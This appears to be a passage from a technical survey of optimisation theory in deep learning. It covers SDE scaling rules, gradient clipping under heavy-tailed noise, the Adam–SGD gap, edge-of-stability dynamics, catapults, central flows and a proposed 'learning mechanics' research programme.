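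The rule may not hold throughout training. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this SDE is accurate mainly near minima. The paper derives other SDEs under weaker assumptions, and these track Adam more closely in its experiments. It also tests a different scaling rule for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, on a language model with 160 million weights.

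### What clipping does to an extreme gradient

Scaling rules concern the usual amount of noise, while gradient clipping deals with rare, very large gradients. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1, a single bad batch with a gradient of 1,000 moves the weight by 100. The drift removes a tenth of the error at each step, so the weight takes about 50 steps to get back to within 0.5 of its best value. In a real network, the jump could also move the weights to a region where the loss surface is quite different, and they might never return.

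Clipping at a threshold $\lambda$ shortens any gradient longer than $\lambda$ to length $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a batch whose gradient exceeds this threshold moves the weight by only 0.5. Normalisation rescales every gradient to the same length, including small ones.

Clipping also introduces a bias. Suppose the gradient is $-1$ in 99% of batches and $+200$ in the other 1%. The average is $+1.01$, so the weight should decrease. With a threshold of 10, the average becomes $-0.89$, so on average the weight moves the wrong way. Only a threshold above 99 gives the right sign. If the noise were symmetric, clipping would shrink the average gradient without reversing it.

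The theory of heavy-tailed gradient noise explained clipping, which engineers had used long before such noise became a topic in deep learning. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) traces clipping to a 2013 paper on recurrent networks, whose gradients can grow enormously as they pass back through a long sequence. Training runs for the language models GPT-3 and LLaMA also used it.

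### Guarantees under infinite variance

If the noise has infinite variance, the expected squared error of SGD is infinite after one step, however small the learning rate. Clipping limits the size of every update, and theorists have used this to prove that clipped SGD converges when the tail index $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. For a smooth convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the error after $K$ steps is at most of order $K^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

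| Tail index | Bound on the error | Steps needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $K^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | $K^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | $K^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |

Nekrasova and colleagues extended these results in October 2026. Earlier theorems required the average of $|\text{noise}|^\alpha$ to be finite, which narrowly excludes a power law with index $\alpha$ itself. The new theorems assume only a limit on the probability of large values, so they cover that case, and they allow the noise to grow with the gradient. At an index of exactly 2, where the variance can still be infinite, the bounds have an extra logarithmic factor, which the team proved is unavoidable.

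The guarantees need a threshold proportional to $K^{1/\alpha}$, where $K$ is the planned length of the run. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a run 1,000 times as long needs a threshold 100 times as high. Engineers usually pick a constant threshold $\lambda$ instead. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that the error then falls only to a floor, which is proportional to $\lambda^{-(\alpha-1)}$ for large thresholds. At $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the floor takes a threshold four times as high. They also construct a loss, with lopsided noise much like the example above, on which no preset learning rates can get clipped SGD below a floor of this order. These are worst-case results for convex problems, and they do not show how much bias clipping causes in a real network.

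In September 2026, Tong and colleagues studied clipping for any smooth loss under lognormal-type noise, which has finite variance. Their guarantee for plain SGD assumes that the learning rate is below a limit set by the curvature, and that the learning rate times the full gradient stays bounded along the whole path. With clipping, the guarantee needs neither assumption, but the factor that measures the effect of the tails stays the same. So for this kind of noise, clipping has been proven to keep training stable at higher learning rates, but not to protect against the tails.

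SignSGD limits extreme values more drastically by replacing each gradient coordinate with its sign, so that every weight moves by exactly the learning rate. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that infinite variance barely affects SignSGD under conditions in which SGD diverges. Yu and colleagues proved convergence under infinite variance for SignSGD and two newer optimisers, Lion and Muon, the last of which applies a similar operation to a whole weight matrix. They argue that this is why Lion and Muon beat Adam on language models. They also note that nobody has an equivalent proof for Adam, and cite work showing that Adam can converge poorly under such noise. Heavy-tailed theory therefore supports clipping and sign updates better than it supports Adam, which it was meant to explain.

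### Why does Adam beat SGD on language models?

"Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?" (2020) measured heavy-tailed gradient noise in BERT and proposed that this noise is why Adam beats SGD on language models. Adam divides gradients by their typical size, so extreme values should disrupt training less. If this explanation is right, Adam's advantage should shrink with larger batches, which average out the noise.

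Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether gradient noise explains Adam's advantage over SGD on three language tasks and two image tasks. They increased the batch size by a factor of about four at a time until it covered the whole training set, and tuned the learning rate at each size. On the language tasks, the gap in training loss between SGD and Adam grew with the batch size and was largest with the full training set, where there is no batch noise. Beyond a certain batch size, SGD's progress per step hardly improved, while Adam's kept improving.

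They also tried gradient descent using only the sign of each gradient coordinate. It could do worse than plain SGD with small batches, where the noise is strongest, but with momentum on the full data set it closed most of the gap to Adam. These experiments contradict the main prediction of the heavy-tail explanation, though they used small models and constant learning rates and don't settle whether heavy tails describe training with small batches.

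One simple explanation for Adam's gain from large batches needs only ordinary Gaussian noise. Suppose that the full gradient for a weight is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the batch gradient is then only slightly more often right than wrong, and the average sign is 0.08. With a batch 16 times as large it is 0.31, and with one 256 times as large it is 0.89. At a fixed learning rate, sign updates therefore make faster progress as the batch grows, until the average sign approaches 1. SGD's average step, by contrast, is 0.1 times the learning rate at every batch size. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive from their SDE that noise slows SignSGD but does not change the speed of SGD.

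In 2024, Kunstner and others proposed an explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD that does not depend on gradient noise. If one word makes up 5% of a text and another 0.0005%, the first contributes roughly 10,000 times as much to the gradient, so gradient descent learns to predict it much sooner. Sign updates move the weights for both words at the same speed. In support of this explanation, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) note in *Is your batch size the problem?* that SGD was much slower than Adam on rare words. A similar gap on image tasks with unbalanced classes vanished when the classes were balanced. Rare words also produce heavy-tailed gradient noise, so the noise and Adam's advantage could occur together without one causing the other.

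To find settings in which SGD does well, Srećković and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum. SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 passages and fell behind with larger ones. With batches of 8 and 16, it beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. Given the same number of tokens, SGD got steadily worse as batches grew, which puts its critical batch size for these models close to 1. Such small batches use modern hardware inefficiently, so the result does not make SGD a practical alternative to Adam.

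More noise therefore narrowed the gap, although the heavy-tail explanation predicts that it would widen it. At small batch sizes, SGD did as well without clipping as with it, but at large ones it diverged without clipping. The heavy-tail explanation predicts the reverse, because tails should be heaviest at small batch sizes. Clipping probably mattered at large batch sizes because training was close to the stability limit, not because of rare batches with extreme gradients.

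In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested the competing explanations on text, images, DNA sequences and molecules, and found that no single one accounted for the gap. A transformer trained on human DNA still did about 11% worse with SGD than with Adam, even though the data has only five symbols and the main ones are nearly equally common, so the gap does not require rare words. On images with unbalanced classes, using a more modern network and clipping removed about 93% of the gap that the 2024 paper had found. Replacing the attention layers of a language model with convolutions left a gap of about the same size.

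Small changes in architecture could even reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues changed one classifier, ResNet-50, step by step to make it more like another, ConvNeXt. The table gives the training loss for each version after one pass through a large image set, with batches of 1,024.

| Network | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| + a different normalisation layer | 7.725 | 7.162 |
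| + a smooth version of ReLU | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| + filters that each process one channel | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

Most settings had a crossover batch size, below which SGD did better and above which Adam did. It was largest for images, which fits the long success of SGD on image classifiers. But Adam was ahead on DNA even with a batch size of 1, and SGD was ahead for ResNet-50 even at 65,536. All the main runs clipped the gradients for both optimisers, so they would not reveal a disadvantage that affects only unclipped SGD.

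Zhang and colleagues explain the crossover with upper bounds on the error of two simpler methods, normalised SGD and SignSGD, under noise of finite variance. For a quadratic loss, the comparison depends on the ratio $r$ of the sum of the curvatures to the largest one. If $r$ is above the cube root of the number of weights, which is 100 for a million weights, the bounds favour normalised SGD at every batch size. If $r$ is below that, they favour SignSGD either at every batch size or only above a crossover batch size. Because the model allows every outcome they observed, its agreement with their results is weak evidence until someone measures $r$ first and predicts the crossover from it.

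### Does the shape of the noise matter?

Li and colleagues tested whether non-Gaussian noise helps image classifiers by training a network on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 75.5% with full-batch gradient descent, 89.4% with SGD, and 89.3% with full gradients plus artificial Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the SGD noise. Both kinds of noise raised accuracy by about 14 points, and the exact shape of the noise made no measurable difference. Malladi and colleagues' simulations of the Adam SDE also came close to the accuracy of real training. These tests suggest that heavy tails explain little of the accuracy of image classifiers, though they don't rule out rare jumps during training.

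Clipping, Adam and sign updates all existed before theorists connected them with heavy tails. Adding heavy-tailed noise on purpose came from the theory, so it is a fairer test of the theory's practical value. For example, Wang and Rhee's clipped power-law noise improved a small classifier of house numbers. *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gong, Batista and Lafaye de Micheaux, 2025) adds alpha-stable noise to each update, starting with a tail index of 1 and moving towards the Gaussian value of 2 as the sharpness settles. The aim is to jump out of narrow valleys early and converge smoothly later.

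They report that the method consistently beat SGD on handwritten digits and house numbers with fully connected networks, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. They tested learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, but only 0.01 for ResNet-50. This is a weak control, because raising the learning rate of plain SGD also adds noise, and Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier at 0.8. The added noise may simply have made up for a learning rate that was too low.

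The paper's theory does not support the method well either. Gong and colleagues' formula makes the tails lighter as sharpness rises, although they describe using heavier tails where the loss is sharper. Their error bound multiplies the noise term for SGD by $(\eta h/2)^{2-\alpha}$, where $h$ is the sharpness. This factor is above 1 when $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, so the bound is then looser than the one for SGD, not tighter as they state. A convincing test would first tune the learning rate and batch size of plain SGD, then compare added heavy-tailed noise with Gaussian noise of similar strength on a larger model.

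## Can a few measured quantities describe the path instead?

Other researchers start from measurements rather than from an assumption about width, as in the neural tangent kernel, or about noise, as in the heavy-tailed account. They record a number that summarises the state of training, such as the sharpness, at every step and look for a law that it follows. The best-established such law applies when every step uses the whole training set, so there is no gradient noise.

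### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, as in the narrow valley of the first section. At a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. With a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies the error along the sharpest direction by $-1.1$, and after 50 steps that error is 117 times as large. We might therefore expect a network's training to diverge if its sharpness rises above 200.

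Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neither happens. In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, until the swings made the loss shoot up after about 215 steps. The loss then came back down, and for the rest of training it was erratic from step to step but fell over longer stretches, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues call the rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability.

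The plateau depends on the learning rate and on momentum. Cutting the learning rate partway through a run raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. With the common form of momentum at a strength of $\beta$, the limit on a quadratic loss is $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, and the sharpness levelled off there.

They found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, in a small transformer trained on text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of these classifiers, a VGG network, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training at the edge of stability with a learning rate of 0.16, which is stable only up to a sharpness of 12.5,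 took 329 steps.

The law has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training because the loss flattens out once the network is confident in its answers. With small batches, the sharpness does not settle at a value predictable from the learning rate and batch size, though higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. It is also unclear why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues report proofs for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, but no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

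### Why training does not diverge

A loss with two weights can reproduce the plateau. Let $u$ be the position across a valley and let the second weight, $s$, be the valley's curvature:

$$L(u, s) = \tfrac12 s\,u^2 - 50\,s.$$

The second term makes the loss fall as $s$ grows, which models progressive sharpening. Gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies $u$ by $1 - 0.01s$ and changes $s$ by $0.5 - 0.005u^2$ at each step. The curvature therefore rises by about 0.5 per step when $u$ is small and falls when $|u|$ is larger than 10. The table starts from $s = 200$ and $u = 1$.

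| Step | Curvature $s$ | Size of $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1 |
| 20 | 210 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 214 | 9.8 |
| 44 | 194 | 28 |
| 51 | 181 | 9.9 |

Once the curvature passes 200, $u$ grows until it pulls the curvature back below the limit. Then $u$ shrinks, the curvature climbs again, and a second cycle begins around step 90.

In a real network no single weight sets the curvature, but Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same feedback appears in any loss whose third derivatives are not negligible. Suppose the weights are a distance $x$ from some reference point, along the sharpest direction $v$. If $S$ is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

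$$\nabla L + x\,S\,v + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S,$$

with all the quantities measured at the reference point. The middle term causes the swings, and a quadratic model of the loss would stop there. The last term comes from the third derivatives. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term moves the weights in the direction in which the sharpness falls fastest. Its strength grows with the square of $x$, and it does not change sign when $x$ does, so the swings to either side both reduce the sharpness.

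Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions that they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. Their proof covers the case in which only one eigenvalue of the Hessian has reached the limit. In practice several often do, and the swings then affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function for which they proved that training ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. Gradient descent also converges on many other well-understood problems, but the final sharpness is often much further below the limit.

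### The same limit in the tangent kernel

For squared loss, the sharpness is closely related to the tangent kernel. Let $J$ be the table of gradients, with one row per training example. The Hessian of the loss is

$$J^\top J + \sum_i r_i\, \nabla^2 f(x_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the error on example $i$. The second part fades as the errors shrink. The first part has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix $JJ^\top$, so the largest eigenvalue of the kernel is approximately the sharpness. In the one-unit network with the correct answer 6, for instance, both are exactly $a^2 + w^2$ at every minimum. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper cites earlier measurements in which the kernel's largest eigenvalue also rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed there.

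Progressive sharpening on squared loss is therefore largely growth in the kernel, which the lazy regime rules out. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks. The frozen-kernel theory gives the right stability limit, but it predicts that training diverges when the learning rate is above that limit, whereas in real networks the kernel can shrink instead.

The one-unit network does this if its kernel starts above the limit. For example, with $a = 5$ and $w = 1$ the kernel is 26, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20.

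| Updates | Output (correct answer: 6) | Loss | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.93 | 24.0 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 20.1 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 1.87 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 6.03 | 0.0005 | 13.9 |

The loss rises 40-fold and then collapses, and training ends at a minimum with about half the original sharpness. Gradient flow from the same start would have ended at a sharpness of 26.8. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behaviour in 2020 and called it a catapult.

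Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, found that the loss spike in a catapult occurs along the top few eigenvectors of the kernel. They trained five-layer networks on 128 images at learning rates above the limit, and split the loss into the part along the kernel's top five eigenvectors and the rest. The spike was entirely in the first part, while the rest of the loss fell almost without interruption. In all their experiments, the spike was confined to ten or fewer directions. The loss can recover so quickly because the network keeps everything it has learned in the other directions.

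They argue that the loss spikes in ordinary small-batch training are also catapults. Each batch has its own kernel matrix, and so its own limit on the learning rate. To test this, they trained a small network on one example at a time, with a learning rate above the limit for only one of the training examples. The loss spiked only when that example came up. In larger networks, the kernel's largest eigenvalue also fell when the loss spiked.

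A catapult could also explain the sudden drop in accuracy that Şimşekli and colleagues interpreted as a jump, since an unusually sharp batch could cause such a drop even if the noise has finite variance. After a catapult, the kernel should be smaller and the loss should soon return to its earlier level, but neither has to happen after a jump into another valley.

Smaller batches vary more in sharpness, so they cause more catapults. On an artificial task, the test loss was 0.74 with the full set of 2,000 examples, 0.71 with batches of 50 and 0.42 with batches of 5. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better features, since the trained network's outputs became sensitive to the same input directions as the true answer. However, batch size affects much more than the number of catapults, so these figures alone do not establish the cause. Their full-batch experiments are better evidence,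 because there they triggered extra catapults by repeatedly raising the learning rate, and the test results improved with the number of catapults.

### A smooth path through the middle of the swings

The exact swings at the edge of stability are erratic, but their average effect is fairly simple. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derived a differential equation, which they call a central flow, for the path that remains after averaging out the swings.

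The derivation starts from the expansion of the gradient above. Averaged over many swings, $x$ is zero, so the middle term cancels. The average of $x^2$ is not zero, so the last term survives. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the averaged weights follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \nabla S(\theta)\right].$$

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. The remaining unknown is $\sigma^2$, and the observed plateau determines it. If the sharpness is at $2/\eta$ and stays there, the penalty must exactly cancel the rise that gradient flow would cause, which gives

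$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,(-\nabla L \cdot \nabla S)}{\lVert \nabla S \rVert^2}.$$

In the two-weight example, this is 100, which we can check directly. The curvature changes by $0.5 - 0.005u^2$ per step, so it can return to its starting value only if $u^2$ averages 100 over the cycle.

While the sharpness is below the limit, the penalty is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix of variances replaces $\sigma^2$. The equation separates two effects of the learning rate that are hard to tell apart in experiments. A higher learning rate moves the weights faster along the path and confines the path to regions of lower sharpness.

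Cohen and colleagues tested the equation on six kinds of network. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model on sorting sequences. LSTMs and Mamba models process a sequence one element at a time. They used gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In each case they ran the optimiser and its central flow from the same starting weights and compared the two.

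The distance between them in parameter space generally stayed small over long runs, while the distance to ordinary gradient flow grew large. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the network's outputs and the size of the swings in each unstable direction. Matching all of these is a much harder test than matching final accuracy, which Li, Malladi and Arora compared for the SDE.

The fit was worse at higher learning rates, with cross-entropy than with squared error, with ReLU units than with smooth ones, and after very large spikes in the loss. The derivation is informal, and nobody has proved when the approximation holds. Computing the flow requires the third derivatives of the loss, which limited the tests to small networks and data sets. Cohen and colleagues expect the results to carry over to larger ones because the edge of stability looks much the same at larger scales.

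The equation led to a new explanation of why RMSProp works. The swings enlarge the gradients, and RMSProp divides by the size of the gradients, so it adjusts its steps to the curvature. It also moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from the flow, the flow drifted into sharper regions and reduced the loss more slowly. The penalty therefore speeds up RMSProp, whereas in plain gradient descent it slows the fall in the loss at any given point.

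All of this applies only to full-batch training without momentum, which almost nobody uses. Cohen and colleagues note that with random batches there may be no single smooth path for the weights to swing around, although an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs. The SDE models are wrong for full-batch training at the edge of stability, because their noise term disappears and they reduce to gradient flow. Replacing Brownian motion with a process that jumps would not help, because full-batch gradients have no noise.

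### What noise does to the order of learning

In simpler networks, theorists can follow the effect of small batches more closely. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation functions between them. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is not linear in the weights. If the target is also a matrix, it splits into patterns called modes, each with a strength given by one of its singular values. For two layers with small starting weights, and under some conditions on the data and the starting point, the learned strength $q$ of a mode with target strength $g$ follows

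$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 2\,q\,(g - q)$$

under gradient flow. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $q$ itself, then fast, then slow again as $q$ approaches $g$. Starting from 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 0.75 and a mode of strength 1 at time 2.3. The loss falls in a series of steps with plateaus between them. In the lazy regime, by contrast, each error pattern decays exponentially from the start.

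Corlouer and colleagues added the noise of SGD to this picture, using an SDE with Gaussian noise whose strength depends on the weights. Without random errors in the training labels, the noise along a mode is small at first, peaks while the network is learning the mode, and vanishes once the mode is learned. For a single mode in a two-layer network, this happens because the random part of the mode's change is proportional to $q(g - q)$, which is zero at $q = 0$ and $q = g$ and largest halfway between. The noise therefore carries information about how far learning has progressed.

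Despite its noise, SGD still learned the modes from strongest to weakest in the experiments, but it took longer than gradient descent to learn each one. The equation for each mode also ends at the same point as gradient flow if the training labels contain no errors; otherwise, the mode's strength keeps fluctuating around its final value.

The exact results assume that the layers start balanced and aligned with the target's modes, and that every batch consists of fresh examples. The main predictions held approximately in experiments that dropped the first two assumptions. These results are good evidence that noise can be secondary to drift when a network learns features, but only for linear networks and noise of finite variance.

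### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginning of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branches of physics. In April 2026 they argued that such a theory should follow the training process, describe averages and totals instead of individual weights, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute.

They base their argument on five kinds of progress. Some simplified models, such as deep linear networks and fixed kernels, have exact solutions. Limits such as infinite width reveal the difference between lazy training and feature learning. Some measured quantities, including the sharpness at the edge of stability and the test loss of large models, follow simple laws; the test loss falls as a power law in data and computation. Theory has clarified the effects of several training settings, for example through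 muP and the SDE scaling rules. Networks with different designs often learn similar internal representations, which suggests that one explanation could cover many of them.

Much of this work relies on the belief that practical networks are finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and suggest that it may apply to depth and the learning rate as well as width. They say it would be refuted by evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that researchers cannot get in any other way.

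At the edge of stability, gradient descent with a finite learning rate does not approximate gradient flow, and it often reaches a different solution, which can be better on new data. The central flow reproduces this effect with a continuous equation that has an explicit sharpness penalty, so the finite steps are not strictly necessary. The hypothesis can therefore accommodate this apparent counterexample, but with a more complicated limit. If theorists can always repair the limit in this way, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. It would be more convincing if someone specified the infinite system first and then showed that finite networks approach it in both their weights and their performance.

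Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Another objection is that current theory covers only models far simpler than a large language model. They concede that a complete theory is far off, but note that engineers already use partial theories, including tangent-kernel methods for tracing predictions to training data. A third objection is that we need a theory of data instead, and they answer that we need both.

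They also consider whether AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They think it more likely that people and AI will make the breakthroughs together, though that forecast could quickly prove wrong. Even if it does, they argue, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it.

Other recent surveys are more cautious about whether a single theory is emerging. Zhao's monograph, which appeared three months later and is not a reply to Simon and colleagues, describes deep learning theory as a family of research programmes that only partly overlap. Each explains something real under its own assumptions, and the same observation can have several incompatible idealised explanations. Huang and Deng organise the field around ideas from physics, as Simon and colleagues do, but name the effects of finite width and finite data as the main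 frontier beyond the idealised limits.

A theory built on summary quantities can also be accurate while explaining little about what a network learns. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of central flows, which treat the loss as a black box. A central flow predicts that a higher learning rate will keep the sharpness lower, but not which features the network will learn as a result or why those features sometimes work better on new data. Simon and colleagues list both questions as open.
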